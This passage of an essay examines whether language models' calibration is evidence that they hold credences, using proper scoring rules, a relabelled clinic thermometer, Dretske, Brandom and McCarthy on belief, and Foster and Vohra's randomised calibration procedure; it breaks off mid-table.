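# Calibration as evidence for or against attributing credences to language models

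## Credence, calibration and what would count as evidence

A credence is a subject's degree of confidence in a proposition, between 0 and 1. Someone who is fairly sure that it will rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.8 in rain. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain, about 30% of the days given a 30% chance, and so on. Many language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce probabilities that come close to calibration on some tasks, and researchers often describe this result in mental terms. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, for example, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues find good calibration in models trained only to predict text, and write that such models "can meaningfully assess confidence". Whether calibration supports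 that description depends on what a credence is and on how else a system could become calibrated.

### What a credence is

Belief alone doesn't capture how confident people are. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson says she believes both that she will go to the gym later today and that the sun will rise tomorrow, but her credence is about 0.8 for the gym visit and about 0.9999 for the sunrise.

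*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) contrasts two views of what credences describe. Mentalists hold that beliefs and preferences are as real as electrons, which also can't be observed directly. On this view, a credence of 0.8 in rain is a state of a person that, together with her wish to stay dry, helps cause her to take an umbrella. Behaviourists hold that a credence is a construct that re-describes choices. If she would pay up to 80 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.8, and there is no further fact about her that could make this number right or wrong.

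The betting definition has well-known counterexamples. Jackson retells one from Eriksson and Hájek, about a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain before him is Everest but is indifferent among all outcomes, so he has no betting prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* adds the case of someone who hates the anxiety of gambling and refuses good bets on things she is sure of. Coherence is also a difficulty, because behaviourists usually derive credences from a theorem that applies only to agents whose preferences obey certain rules of rationality, and real people break those rules. For example, someone who has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and bets accordingly, will pay $105 for a pair of bets that returns $100 whatever happens. On the strict behaviourist account, it is unclear whether this person has credences. Jackson thinks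 she does, and treats credences as mental states of actual people that can be "fuzzy, messy, irrational, and incoherent".

To attribute credences to a language model, a behaviourist needs only the right pattern of choices, while a mentalist needs an internal state with the right functional role, meaning its causes, its effects and how it combines with other states. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute credences to models have the mentalist reading in mind, since they mostly collect reports and answer frequencies rather than evidence of consistent choices. The attributions also presuppose that a model's credence would be the same kind of state as a person's, but implemented in silicon instead of neurons.

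A mentalist can still use behaviour as evidence. Dietrich and List point out that archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived, and their theories are about much more than pots. A calibration score could in principle serve in the same way as evidence about a language model's credences.

### Calibration and scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on five days and a 20% chance on five others. It rains on four of the 80% days and one of the 20% days. The stated probabilities match the frequencies, so the forecaster is calibrated over these ten days. Only sets of forecasts can be calibrated, so one dry day after an 80% forecast doesn't show that anything is wrong. Small sets are also a poor guide. Even if the true chance of rain were 80% on each of five independent days, it would rain on exactly four of them only about 41% of the time.

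A forecaster who gave 50% on all ten days would also have been calibrated, since it rained on five of them. But this forecaster lacks resolution, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate cases whose outcomes differ in frequency.

Scoring rules grade forecasts numerically against outcomes. A scoring rule is proper if the expected score is best when the stated probability equals the true one. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, rain is coded as 1 and no rain as 0, and the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome. The expected penalty is 0.42 for an honest forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Squaring the distance removes this incentive, because the expected penalty for 70% drops to 0.21 while the penalty for 100% stays at 0.30.

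The squared version, averaged over forecasts, is the Brier score. With p for the stated probability of the event and y for the outcome, it is

Brier score = mean of (p − y)²

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log loss = −log p(y)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. Both are also strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability gives the best expected score, as the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains. On the ten days above, the forecaster who distinguished wet days from dry ones has a Brier score of 0.16 and an average log loss of 0.50 (with natural logarithms). The forecaster who gave 50% every day has 0.25 and 0.69. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference in their scores comes from resolution.

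### How researchers read confidence from a language model

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and converts the logits x into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(token k) = exp(x_k / T) / sum over all tokens i of exp(x_i / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the user can change to make the distribution sharper or flatter. To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation. In Keeling and Street's running example, the question is who directed *Fight Club*. The program might draw "David" and then "Fincher". The probability of the full answer is the probability of "David" multiplied by the probability of "Fincher" after "David".

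Pretraining sets the model's probabilities by adjusting its numerical weights to lower the log loss on each next token in an enormous body of text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the resulting base model as a completion engine, good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. Post-training on example conversations and human rankings of answers then turns it into a chatbot and changes its probabilities.

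The probabilities discussed so far are probabilities of tokens. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) surveys three kinds of method that researchers use to get a number for a proposition. The first is stated confidence. Researchers ask the model how sure it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and a reply of "75%" counts as a confidence of 0.75. The second is agreement among repeated answers. If researchers ask 100 times who directed the film and the model answers "David Fincher" 95 times, they put the confidence at 0.95. This works even when a company sells access to a model without showing its token probabilities. The third uses the output probabilities directly. Researchers present the sentence "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

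These methods can disagree, and studies have ranked them differently. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities conditional on sampled answers, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities did better on less common questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews these results and finds that the ranking can change with the measure used, even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the signal and the measure.

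### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that researchers generally mean their credence attributions literally. Talk of a model's confidence isn't just shorthand for its token probabilities, because researchers speak of a model's confidence that an inference is valid or that Fincher directed a film, not only that one token follows another. Keeling and Street also reject the idea that researchers merely want usable numbers from a model, because many of those researchers say they want models to be honest about their own internal states.

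Their metaphysical claim is that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences. They set aside models' own reports of confidence, since training on human text would produce such reports anyway, and look instead for abilities that credences would best explain. A model that can navigate a simulated space by text commands and then describe it might have degrees of confidence about the layout, or it might have picked up statistical patterns in language that suffice for the task. Somewhat better evidence comes from probes, small separate networks that use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether the sentence it is processing is true. Their success shows that the model contains information about truth, but not that this information takes the form of a belief, let alone a proposition paired with a degree of confidence.

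The epistemic claim is the most damaging to arguments from calibration. Keeling and Street say that even if models have credences, current techniques may fail to track them. A single stated confidence is a random draw from several that the model could have produced. Agreement among answers depends on settings outside the model. For example, a model that chooses between two answers with logits 2 and 0 gives the favoured answer 88% of the time at temperature 1, 98% at temperature 0.5 and 73% at temperature 2. Keeling and Street allow that temperature 1, the usual value in training, is a non-arbitrary choice, and that sampling from the full distribution avoids a similar distortion. But they still see no account of why a model's credences should show up in how often it gives each answer.

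Output probabilities attach to tokens rather than propositions, which makes it hard to read credences from them. Suppose that after the question "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" a model puts 60% on "Yes", 5% on "sure" and "absolutely" together, 20% on "No", 10% on "probably" and 5% on irrelevant words. Taking 0.60 as its credence ignores the other ways of saying yes. Including them gives 0.65, but then the figures for yes and no add up to 0.85 rather than 1. Dividing by that total gives 0.76, but this leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, with its own degree of confidence. Rewording the question can change all these numbers.

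Newer evidence weakens parts of this case. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 requests to a range of models about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked for a probability in some requests and a decision in others, such as whether to take a bet at 2:1 odds, which an ideally rational agent should accept once its credence passes one third. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and adding a second inferred number did not detectably improve them. Stated probabilities were relatively good measurements of the inferred number,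 especially in the strongest models.

This answers much of the worry about random draws, because a noisy report can still be a good measurement. The result is also direct evidence of credences for philosophers who hold that a system has beliefs whenever assuming it is rational predicts its actions well enough, though Smolin and Wilder do not commit themselves to that view. A mentalist will want more evidence, because all 16 answers start from the same patient record or game transcript, and separate computations on the same text could agree without a common internal state behind them. Coherence of this kind also does not establish calibration. The inferred number comes from the models' answers alone, without the outcomes, so a model could pass this test with numbers that are all far too high.

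### The test for evidence

Three questions about calibration are easily confused: whether it is necessary for credence, whether it is sufficient, and whether it is evidence of credence. A single badly calibrated subject with credences would show that calibration is not necessary, and a single calibrated system without credences would show that it is not sufficient. Calibration could still be evidence of credence, just as fever is evidence of influenza without being necessary or sufficient for it.

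Calibration may be only partial evidence about whether a language model has credences. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for a belief-like state in a model: it should track the truth, be logically consistent, work the same way across subjects, and guide the model's output. Calibration is closest to the truth condition, which a system could meet while failing the other three.

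The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains the standard test from probability theory: an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the support. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. Calibration therefore supports attributing credences to a language model only to the extent that it is more probable in a system with credences than in one without.

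Suppose that 60% of systems with credences would pass a certain calibration test, and 50% of systems without them. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so a pass is only weak evidence of credences. Someone who thought it 30% likely that a given model has credences (odds of 3 to 7) should move to about 34% after learning that the model passed. If only 10% of systems without credences would pass, the ratio would be 6 and the same person should move to 72%. If 90% of them would pass, perhaps because engineers build such systems to be calibrated, the ratio would be two thirds and the pass would count against credences, lowering the probability to 22%.

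The argument therefore depends largely on how easily a system without credences becomes calibrated, which a good score alone doesn't show. Nobody has surveyed systems with and without credences to find what percentage of each is calibrated. This would particularly trouble likelihoodists, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, want to weigh evidence only where the likelihoods are completely objective. We can still make a rough estimate, starting with devices so simple that almost no one would attribute degrees of confidence to them.

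## A thermometer

A thermometer can be perfectly calibrated, yet almost nobody thinks it believes anything. If it doesn't, a good calibration score alone can't show that a language model has credences. But this simple version of the objection conflates two meanings of "calibrated".

### Two senses of calibration

An instrument is calibrated when its readings match the quantity it measures. *On Inventing Temperature and the Realness of Properties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one way to calibrate a thermometer. The method sets freezing water at 0 degrees and boiling water at 100. A mixture of 99 parts freezing water and one part boiling water is then at 1 degree, and other proportions give the marks in between. If the mercury rises by the same amount for each degree, evenly spaced marks can be used from then on.

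Calibration means something different for a forecaster, whose probabilities must match how often the predicted events happen. Only a set of forecasts can be well or badly calibrated in this sense, whereas a single thermometer reading of 39°C in a mouth at 38°C is wrong by itself. An ordinary thermometer gives no probabilities, so it is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated in the forecaster's sense. Someone who thinks that calibration shows credence could fairly dismiss the thermometer example because it uses the word in a different sense.

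A small change to the thermometer repairs the objection. Suppose that during an outbreak a clinic takes the temperatures of 1,000 patients and then tests each of them for the infection, with these results:

| Thermometer reading | Patients | Infected | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 37.5°C | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 37.5 to 38.5°C | 250 | 75 | 30% |
| Above 38.5°C | 150 | 120 | 80% |

The clinic covers the degree marks with a strip of tape showing the new labels, so the staff now read a probability of infection off the glass. As long as later patients resemble the first 1,000, about 80% of those with a reading of 80% will have the infection, and likewise for the other labels. The thermometer is now calibrated in the forecaster's sense. It also has resolution, since its Brier score on the original patients is 0.105, compared with 0.174 for giving every patient the overall infection rate of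 22.5%.

The relabelled thermometer would work just as well if a fault in the glass made every temperature reading a degree too high, as long as the fault was there from the start. The clinic counted infections at each height of the mercury, so the labels are right whatever the true temperatures were. An instrument can therefore pass the forecaster's test of calibration even if it fails the instrument maker's.

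The relabelled thermometer is a real counterexample to the claim that calibration suffices for credence. The probabilities it produces match the frequencies and separate sick patients from healthy ones, but it is a glass tube of mercury and has no credences.

The clinic counted how often each reading went with infection and printed the result. The same method works for any instrument and any outcome that people can check. A system fitted to outcomes in this way will be calibrated on similar cases whether or not it has credences. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and a good score on those cases is almost no evidence for or against credences.

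### What the thermometer lacks

It seems obvious that a thermometer has no beliefs, but the reason matters, because a language model might have whatever the thermometer lacks. Having a belief takes more than carrying information that people can use. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that people learn about the world from dictionaries, and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow. The dictionary and the snow carry this information without knowing anything.

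In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (1983) defines information strictly. A signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but lower given that knowledge alone. Dretske's thermometer reads 72°F and would not do so unless his room were at 72°F, so it carries information about his room but not about yours, even if yours is also at 72°F.

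Suppose someone draws a ball at random from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones. You don't know that the ball is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that you have the information that it is, even though the probability is 0.94. By this standard, a reading of 80% on the relabelled thermometer doesn't carry the information that the patient is infected. At most it carries the information that the patient's temperature is in a range where infection is common.

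Information in this sense can't be false, but beliefs can, so Dretske needs an account of how a state can misrepresent. He starts from maps, where a patch of blue ink means water because mapmakers gave it that function. It still means water when the mapmaker puts a lake in the wrong place. Nobody assigns functions to brain states, but Dretske thinks they acquire them through learning. A child who sees enough birds and non-birds, and is corrected when wrong, develops an internal state that responds to birds. When an airplane sets off the same state and the child says "bird", the child has a false belief.

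The relabelled thermometer passes part of this test. If the printer had put 80% where the clinic counted 30%, the tape would misstate the risk, but only because the clinic uses it to show risk. Feser (2010), explaining Dretske, makes the same point about a faulty doorbell. Its ringing counts as a false signal that someone has pressed the button only because of what people use doorbells for. So the thermometer lacks a function of its own that it acquired by learning.

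In Dretske's later work, a state's job of indicating something also has to involve behaviour. On Stich's summary, conditioning can link an internal state to a movement because the state indicates something about the surroundings. The state then has the function of indicating that thing, and since it also helps to shape behaviour, it is a belief or at least a "proto-belief". The height of the mercury indicates the temperature, but it doesn't make the thermometer do anything.

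Dretske was writing about plain belief, so this account has to be extended to cover credences. If a patient given an 80% chance of being ill turns out to be healthy, that doesn't show the 80% was false, so a credence can't misrepresent in the way that "bird" does when applied to an airplane. Perhaps a credence's function is to match how often claims turn out true in cases of a given kind. Calibration would then be a sign that the credence performs this function well, but it wouldn't show whether the function belongs to the system or to the people who built it.

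A reading also lacks a definite proposition, which every credence has. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Dretske observe that a thermometer registers the temperature of whatever it is in, whether coffee, a living room or a mouth, and that its function isn't to indicate which. If a nurse dipped the relabelled thermometer into her coffee, the mercury would rise past the last mark and the reading would be an 80% chance of infection. The nurse has to supply the proposition that this patient is infected, because the thermometer gives only a number.

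Robert Brandom, building on Wilfrid Sellars, holds that the crucial difference is understanding. Iron reliably rusts in damp conditions, a thermostat reliably responds to cold, and a trained parrot can reliably squawk "red" at red things. Brandom denies that the thermostat or the parrot understands its responses, because neither has the concept of what it is responding to. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* he identifies the content of a concept with its role in reasoning, which includes what counts as a reason for applying it and what follows from applying it.

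On this view, even when the nurse and the tape both give 80%, only the nurse can reason from that number and revise it. She can infer that the patient has a 20% chance of being healthy and should stay away from the maternity ward. Suppose the outbreak then fades, and the clinic sees a quarter as many infected patients as before but the same number of uninfected ones. The top range would then contain 30 infected patients and 30 uninfected ones, and the right probability would be 50%. A nurse who heard that the outbreak was fading could work out that 80% was now too high, while the thermometer would keep showing 80% until somebody changed the tape.

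The clinic could also print the probability that the patient is healthy, so that the tape reads "80% infected, 20% healthy". The two numbers would be coherent, but only because the printer calculates the second by subtracting the first from 100. If the tape read "80% infected, 30% healthy" instead, we would say the printer was faulty, whereas a nurse with those degrees of confidence would be irrational. Hofweber and colleagues draw this distinction by calling a toaster arational, meaning that it doesn't fall short of the standards of rationality because they don't apply to it.

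### Beliefs as useful attributions

Dretske and Brandom both ask what a state must be like to count as a belief. Daniel Dennett asks instead when it helps an observer to explain a system in terms of beliefs. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) describes Dennett's three "stances". In the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from its parts and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we predict from its purpose, so we can know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or circuits. In the intentional stance, we credit the system with beliefs and goals and expect it to do whatever it believes will achieve those goals.

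The design stance is enough to predict a thermometer's readings, because we only need to know what the thermometer is for. Supposing that it also believes the patient is ill adds no further prediction. Attributing a single belief to a person, however, helps us predict many things. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example of someone who keeps investing in the S&P, the American stock index. We can infer that this person expects it to go up even if they never say so, and we could also guess what they would advise a friend.

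Levinstein and Herrmann thought that language models provided much more limited evidence because a model only generates tokens. Smolin and Wilder later found that one inferred number per case predicts both a capable model's stated probabilities and its decisions, which suggests a richer pattern than Levinstein and Herrmann had to work with. A thermometer can't show a similar pattern because it gives only one kind of reading and makes no decisions.

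The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that even very simple machines could have beliefs. His example in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) is a thermostat that turns the heat on when a room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes exactly three possible beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK, but no belief about whether the heat is on.

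The philosopher John Searle found this absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and includes the answer among his favourite exaggerated claims about computers. McCarthy wrote that he made the claim partly to provoke, and that nobody needs the concept of belief to understand a thermostat. He included thermostats because he thought a general theory of machine beliefs would be simpler if it covered the trivial cases, just as arithmetic is simpler if it counts one as a number, with a stone corresponding to zero.

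A thermometer seems to fall between the stone and the thermostat, since its state changes with its surroundings but it does not act on them. The nearest case McCarthy discusses is a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this would help someone repair it, but a thermometer has no control over a furnace to restore.

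If McCarthy's approach did give the thermometer beliefs, the premise that it believes nothing would be false, but this would not strengthen the case for calibration as evidence of credences. McCarthy attributes beliefs to the thermostat because they are consistent, arise from observation and lead to actions that serve its goal, not because they are accurate. When the upstairs of his own house overheated, one hypothesis was that the thermostat there mistakenly believed it was too cold. A thermostat with a bad sensor would have the same three beliefs as a good one but would be wrong more often. These beliefs also don't come in degrees, so even McCarthy's thermostat has no credences.

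### Treating people as thermometers

People can also be compared to thermometers. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, White (2009) says that we treat someone as a thermometer when we use their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. He asks whether we should treat ourselves the same way. If we did, it seems we couldn't trust our own convictions over someone else's without some prior reason to think ourselves more likely to be right.

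White assumes that the people he is reading have beliefs, but the method doesn't depend on this. Suppose the clinic employs an experienced doctor who sorts patients at a glance into "probably infected", "possibly infected" and "probably fine". The clinic can count infections in each group and attach a percentage to each phrase, as it did with the mercury. The staff would then know how much to rely on the doctor, and the count would be the same if she were secretly using a thermometer to sort patients. Our excellent reasons for thinking that she has beliefs about her patients come from everything else we know about her and about people in general.

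If a company finds that its language model's answers are right 90% of the time when the stated confidence is 90%, it has good reason to rely on those numbers for similar questions. It could have the same reason to rely on an instrument such as a thermometer.

### Four conditions on a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions on a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

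Accuracy means the state should be right about claims where we would expect the model to know the answer. If the state is a credence, Herrmann and Levinstein would grade it with a strictly proper scoring rule. Coherence means the credences should roughly obey the laws of probability, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Uniformity means the model should represent truth the same way across subjects, so that a method for reading its beliefs about cities also works for its beliefs about numbers.

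Under the use criterion, the state should help determine the model's output in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then altering its internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the original representation.

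These conditions are for language models, but they are easy to apply to the relabelled thermometer:

| Condition | Does the thermometer meet it? | Does calibration address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes, for patients like the first 1,000 | Partly |
| Coherence | Hardly: it can't combine or reword propositions | No |
| Uniformity | No: it covers only one subject | No |
| Use | No: only the staff act on the reading | No |

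Calibration is only part of accuracy, because a proper scoring rule also rewards resolution. Herrmann and Levinstein mention calibration in a footnote as a possible addition to the accuracy condition. They suggest testing it on claims that a model couldn't reasonably believe or disbelieve, such as the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A sensible credence in that claim would be about 0.5.

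Levinstein and Herrmann also have evidence that accuracy alone is a poor guide. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, and the probes were accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences, so the probes had not found a general representation of truth.

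Many other properties coincide with truth on any set of claims that researchers can check. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include being true and easy to verify online, and being true and believed by most Westerners. A calibration test also needs checkable claims, so it has the same weakness. A number that actually measured how widely people accept a claim could match the frequency of truth very well on trivia questions, but not on claims that most people are wrong about.

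### The range of a language model

An obvious reply is that the comparison is unfair because the relabelled thermometer covers one disease in one clinic, while a language model can give a probability for almost any sentence, including sentences nobody has written before.

Covering more subjects would not by itself give an instrument beliefs. Suppose the clinic bought 10,000 instruments, relabelled each for a different outcome, from infections to thunderstorms, and put them in one cabinet. The cabinet would be calibrated on 10,000 subjects but would have no more beliefs than the first thermometer.

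The better version of the reply concerns how the model became calibrated. The cabinet works because someone counted outcomes for every instrument in it. Nobody could do that for every question people might ask a language model. If a model is calibrated on subjects for which nobody has fitted its probabilities to outcomes, the clinic's method can't explain that calibration, and something in the model must generalise from one subject to another.

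Research on models' internal activity shows that such generalisation happens. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. The game has far too many positions for a model to memorise, yet probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%.

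Goldstein and Levinstein use findings like this to argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. The conditions are that a system's internal states carry information about the world, cause its behaviour, support reasoning of a familiar kind, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection, which for a language model is training. A thermometer clearly meets the first condition and arguably the fourth, since a higher column stands for a higher temperature. It fails the other three, at least if selection has to shape the device itself rather than its maker's plans. On this evidence, language models differ from thermometers in some of the ways that Dretske and Brandom thought important.

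But calibration is not one of the five conditions. Researchers established the difference by looking inside models and intervening on them, and a calibration score could not have replaced that work. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that beliefs require both representation and stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence on such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

It is also unclear whether a model's calibration across many subjects comes from a single general mechanism. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that the pattern of activity separating true from false sentences can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, and they count it as weak evidence against uniformity. A model with many such local patterns would be a little more like the cabinet of instruments than its fluent answers make it seem.

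The range of subjects a language model covers therefore strengthens the argument from calibration but does not make it conclusive. Calibration on subjects that nobody fitted the model to is harder to achieve without credences than calibration on the clinic's patients, so the likelihood ratio should be higher. This range also lets researchers ask a model about a claim, its negation and a paraphrase and check whether the three answers are consistent, which would make no sense for a thermometer.

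## A table of rain frequencies and a forecaster who knows nothing

The relabelled thermometer responds to the patient it measures, but calibration doesn't require even that. A table that gives the same number every day can be perfectly calibrated, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can ensure that their forecasts become calibrated, whatever the weather does.

### Three forecasts of the same weather

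Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a printed table gives a 30% chance of rain for every day of the year. Like the earlier forecaster who gave 50% every day, the table is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so nobody could use it to decide which days to carry an umbrella.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition of the Brier score that measures the two properties separately:

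Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

We compute the parts by grouping the days by forecast and finding how often it rained in each group. The calibration term is the average squared difference between each day's forecast and the frequency of rain in its group, so it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resolution is the average squared difference between the frequency of rain in each day's group and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the overall frequency of rain times the frequency of dry days, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and depends only on the weather.

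We can now add two human forecasters. The cautious one gives a 90% chance of rain on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on exactly 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Her resolution is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.12. The blunt one sorts the days in the same way but says 100% and 0%. His forecasts are ten percentage points away from the rain frequency in each group, so his calibration term is 0.01.

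| Forecaster | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table (30% every day) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Cautious (90% or 10%) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Blunt (100% or 0%) | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The blunt forecaster is miscalibrated, but his Brier score is less than half the table's because he can tell which days are likely to be wet. Log loss penalizes him more heavily, because it is infinite when he gives rain a 0% chance and it rains. But if he said 99% and 1% instead of 100% and 0%, his average log loss would be 0.47, well below the table's 0.61.

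His error is also easy to repair. An onlooker who kept a record of his forecasts could replace his 100% with 90% and his 0% with 10%, much as the clinic relabelled its thermometer, and his scores would then equal the cautious forecaster's. No relabelling can improve the table's scores. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, make the general point that relabelling can bring the calibration term down to zero, and that the remainder, uncertainty minus resolution, is the best Brier score possible for that way of sorting the days. They call this remainder refinement and take it to reflect the forecaster's expertise. The onlooker doesn't have to wait for a complete record. Each time the blunt forecaster says 100%, the onlooker can announce how often it has rained after his earlier forecasts of 100%. In the long run this scores about as well as relabelling with hindsight.

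Statisticians draw the same distinction. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2021), Foster and Hart observe that nobody blames a statistician for missing an obscure combination of variables that would have improved a prediction, and that whoever finds it has made a discovery. But if tripling the predictions would have improved them, people would ask whether the statistician had looked at them at all.

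A language model can be calibrated in the same way as the table. If it answers 70% of the questions on a quiz correctly and gives 70% confidence for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. Reports of good calibration should therefore include a measure of resolution.

### Why a predictable forecaster can fail

The table still depends on one fact about the weather, the overall frequency of rain, so it stops being calibrated if the climate changes. Someone might hope for a method that is sure to be calibrated whatever the weather.

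In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proves that coherent Bayesians expect to be calibrated. A coherent Bayesian has credences that obey the laws of probability and updates them on the evidence in the standard way. Before seeing any weather, she is certain that in the long run it will rain on 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Dawid wondered whether any coherent set of credences would be calibrated for every possible sequence of wet and dry days. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none would be, and Dawid gave a similar argument the same year.

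Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, explains the argument with an adversary who controls the weather. The adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise, so it rains after every forecast of 40%. Every forecast is off by at least 50 points. Studying the whole history of the weather would not help the forecaster, as long as some rule fixes each forecast from the past, because the adversary could use the same rule to work out the forecast in advance. Oakes's adversary is less extreme and sets only the chance of rain, using a formula that never returns the number the forecaster announced.

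The argument shows that every such rule fails on some sequences, although real weather is not chosen to make forecasters fail. Belot proves that these sequences are typical in a sense from topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with notions such as closeness. Sequences can be typical in this sense without being probable. The coherent Bayesian gives them a total probability of zero, so she is certain of being calibrated even though she may turn out not to be.

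This suggests that calibration is not necessary for having credences. A coherent Bayesian has credences if anyone does. If the world happened to follow one of the sequences on which she is miscalibrated, we would still say she had credences, but that they were a bad guide to the world.

### How to become calibrated without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, found that the forecaster can beat the adversary by randomising. She might announce 30% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3, and the adversary has to choose the weather before learning which number she drew. This lets her get as close to perfect calibration as she likes in the long run, on any sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about what produces it.

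*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra 2011) explains why with an argument from game theory. If the adversary had to announce a strategy first, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded. She would then be nearly calibrated in the long run. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who may randomise loses nothing by committing first. So the forecaster must have some randomised strategy that keeps her nearly calibrated in the long run against every adversary.

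This argument shows that a strategy exists without saying what it is. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, supplies a simple one. It works as follows:

1. The forecaster divides the scale from 0 to 100% into equal ranges and uses only their midpoints as forecasts. With five ranges, these are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. For each forecast, she records how many days she has used it and how many of those days were rainy.
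2. Each day she looks for a forecast whose frequency of rain so far lies within its range, and announces it. A forecast that she has never used counts as being within its range.
3. If there is no such forecast, she finds two neighbouring ones where it has rained too often after the lower and too rarely after the higher. She picks one of the two at random, with more probability on the one that has the smaller error so far.

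The error in step 3 is the distance from the observed frequency to the nearest edge of the range, multiplied by the share of days on which she used that forecast. If every forecast is out of range, a suitable pair always exists. It can't have rained too rarely after the lowest forecast, because its range starts at zero, so it must have rained too often. Similarly, it must have rained too rarely after the highest. Somewhere on the scale, then, there are two neighbouring forecasts where it rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one.

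Suppose her record after 100 days is this:

| Forecast | Range | Days used | Rainy days | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 to 20% | 20 | 8 | 40%, too high |
| 30% | 20 to 40% | 20 | 10 | 50%, too high |
| 50% | 40 to 60% | 20 | 4 | 20%, too low |
| 70% | 60 to 80% | 20 | 10 | 50%, too low |
| 90% | 80 to 100% | 20 | 12 | 60%, too low |

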